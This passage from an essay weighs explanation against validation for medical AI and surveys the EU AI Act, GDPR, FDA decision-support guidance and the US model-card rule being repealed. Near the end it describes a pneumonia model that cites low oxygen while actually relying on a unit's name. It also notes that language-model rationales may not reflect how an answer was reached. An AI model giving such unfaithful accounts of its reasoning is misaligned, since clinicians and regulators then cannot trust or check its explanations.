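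Defenders of explanation can reply that this criticism doesn't apply to Rudin's scorecards, and that validation yields only an average. If a model is right for 95% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether this patient is among the other 5%. That is true, but she can't learn this from an unfaithful explanation either, and it may make her more confident in a wrong answer. This argument for explanation is stronger when she can check the explanation against the patient's record.

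In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that prioritising interpretability is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time without help, and whether they follow a system's advice doesn't depend on whether it is right. If they follow a black box that is 90% accurate in half of their cases, they will be right 80% of the time. If they follow an interpretable model that is 86% accurate in nine cases out of ten, they will be right about 84% of the time.

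Researchers have to measure whether doctors behave this way. The experiments on clinicians showed that accepting more advice isn't a benefit in itself. Training doctors to use the more accurate model might also work better than giving them a less accurate one.

### The AI Act's duties, and their postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires both testing and information, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. Annex III adds other uses, including emergency patient triage, health insurance pricing and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for a medical purpose may fall outside both lists, even if doctors use it.

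Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. That wording seems to allow systems with no such ability.

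Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output and override it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. Citations or written reasons could help them decide when to override. The article doesn't require anyone to trace what happened inside the network.

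Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards, on quality management.

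The Act will not cover a system already on the market when the rules start to apply unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic model in 2029 that never had to meet Article 13, if the developer had sold the first copy before August 2028 and kept the design unchanged. Language models change often, so the reach of this exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

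The duties for medical devices may also shrink. The new regulation allows the European Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, where device law already gives equal protection, and the cases must be specified by August 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of laws in Annex I as part of simplifying the device rules. If medical devices moved to the part of the list that now includes machinery, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

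### Who can demand an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, and the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whom a triage system placed at the back of the queue could qualify, but not one whose cancer a diagnostic device missed, unless the device also fell under Annex III.

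The hospital has to explain its decision, not how the network works. If a nurse used the system's triage score but also judged the patient's breathing herself, the explanation should mention both. A link to a guideline wouldn't be enough, because it would leave out the part the system played. The model's own rationale wouldn't be enough either if the nurse had decided on other grounds.

The July regulation neither changed nor postponed Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems seems to cover the whole Act. It is therefore doubtful whether any patient can currently use the right that Article 86 grants.

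The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already comes closer to requiring a faithful account. It lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a woman who couldn't get a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

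In a medical case, a plausible explanation that didn't match the model's actual process should fail this test. An explanation based on the counterfactual tests auditors use might pass, even if nobody had looked inside the model. But the right offers little help when a doctor genuinely makes the final decision.

### The FDA's test: can a clinician review the basis?

In the US, a good explanation can keep software from counting as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but a law from 2016 exempts some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the four conditions:

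- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's intended use, inputs and general method, the data behind that method, and the validation results. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows the doctor which guideline it used, how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information was missing. In another,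 the software ranks cancer drugs, identifies the studies behind the ranking and briefly summarizes how strong each study is.

Citations are therefore useful but not sufficient. A written rationale can also help, because the FDA wants doctors to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". When a program matches a patient to a guideline by fixed rules, the rationale can describe what the program did. A language model's rationale may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and the guidance doesn't recommend testing for this. A developer who builds on a closed model may also find it harder to describe the training data, since the model's owner may not disclose them.

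Some software remains a device however well its output is explained. The FDA considers that doctors making urgent decisions lack the time to review the basis for the software's advice and are more prone to automation bias. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from factors such as blood pressure and smoking, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes "time critical". Software that advises patients directly also remains a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce the rules against all of it.

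Software that counts as a device is still legal, but the FDA can, depending on the risk, require evidence that it is safe and effective. A developer can therefore either make the software's advice reviewable or accept device regulation. The second option is close to what London recommends.

The weakness of the first option is that the legal test depends on what the developer intends the software to enable. Doctors who can review the basis for advice may still fail to do so properly, as the experiment with the CORA assistant showed. The FDA acknowledges that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but its guidance isn't binding.

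### The disappearing labels in health records

Since January 2025, US federal rules have also required certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to offer hospitals and other users 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for monitoring it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. The aim, as Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported, was to give clinicians a consistent set of basic facts for judging an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety.

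None of this explains why a model made an individual prediction. A hospital could learn that developers had tested a sepsis alert on few children, but not why the alert went off for a particular child.

In October 2026 the responsible agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), finalised a rule known as HTI-5 that abolishes these disclosures. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the removal of the "AI model cards" among the rule's main changes. The final rule kept this change even though it drops only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, compared with 34 in the proposal. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back.

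The rule hasn't taken effect yet. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, or 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January. The old duty therefore still formally applies in early December.

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That may be fair if few doctors opened the model cards, but a committee deciding whether to buy a tool has more use for them than a doctor at the bedside. The change is also a loss for anyone who thinks validation matters more than explanation, because a hospital can't rely on a test without knowing which patients and which task it covered. Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, though a small clinic has less power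 to insist.

### What would satisfy each duty

The entries below are readings of the legal texts, not rulings by courts or regulators.

| Duty | Citation | Written rationale | Documentation | Account of internal mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Helpful, not enough | Helpful, not enough | Required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | Helpful, not enough | Helpful, not enough | Needed, along with the means to override | Not required |
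| AI Act, Article 86 (doubtful before December 2027) | Not enough | Enough if it gives the system's role and the real main elements of the decision | Not enough | Not required |
| GDPR, fully automated decisions | Not enough | Enough if it describes the process actually applied | Not enough | Not required in mathematical form |
| FDA's review condition | Helpful, not enough | Helpful, not enough | Recommended, along with facts about the patient | Not required |
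| ONC's source attributes (until HTI-5 takes effect) | Not enough | Not enough | Enough | Not required |

Most of these duties require usable information, not a faithful account of what caused the output. The pneumonia model described earlier cited low oxygen but relied on the name of the intensive care unit. Its developer could supply honest test results, clear instructions and a link to the right guideline, and the doctor could confirm the oxygen reading. That could meet the FDA's condition and Article 13 without anyone discovering that the unit's name influenced the output.

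The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Testing for this might reveal the fault if the developer tried the model in a hospital whose units had different names.
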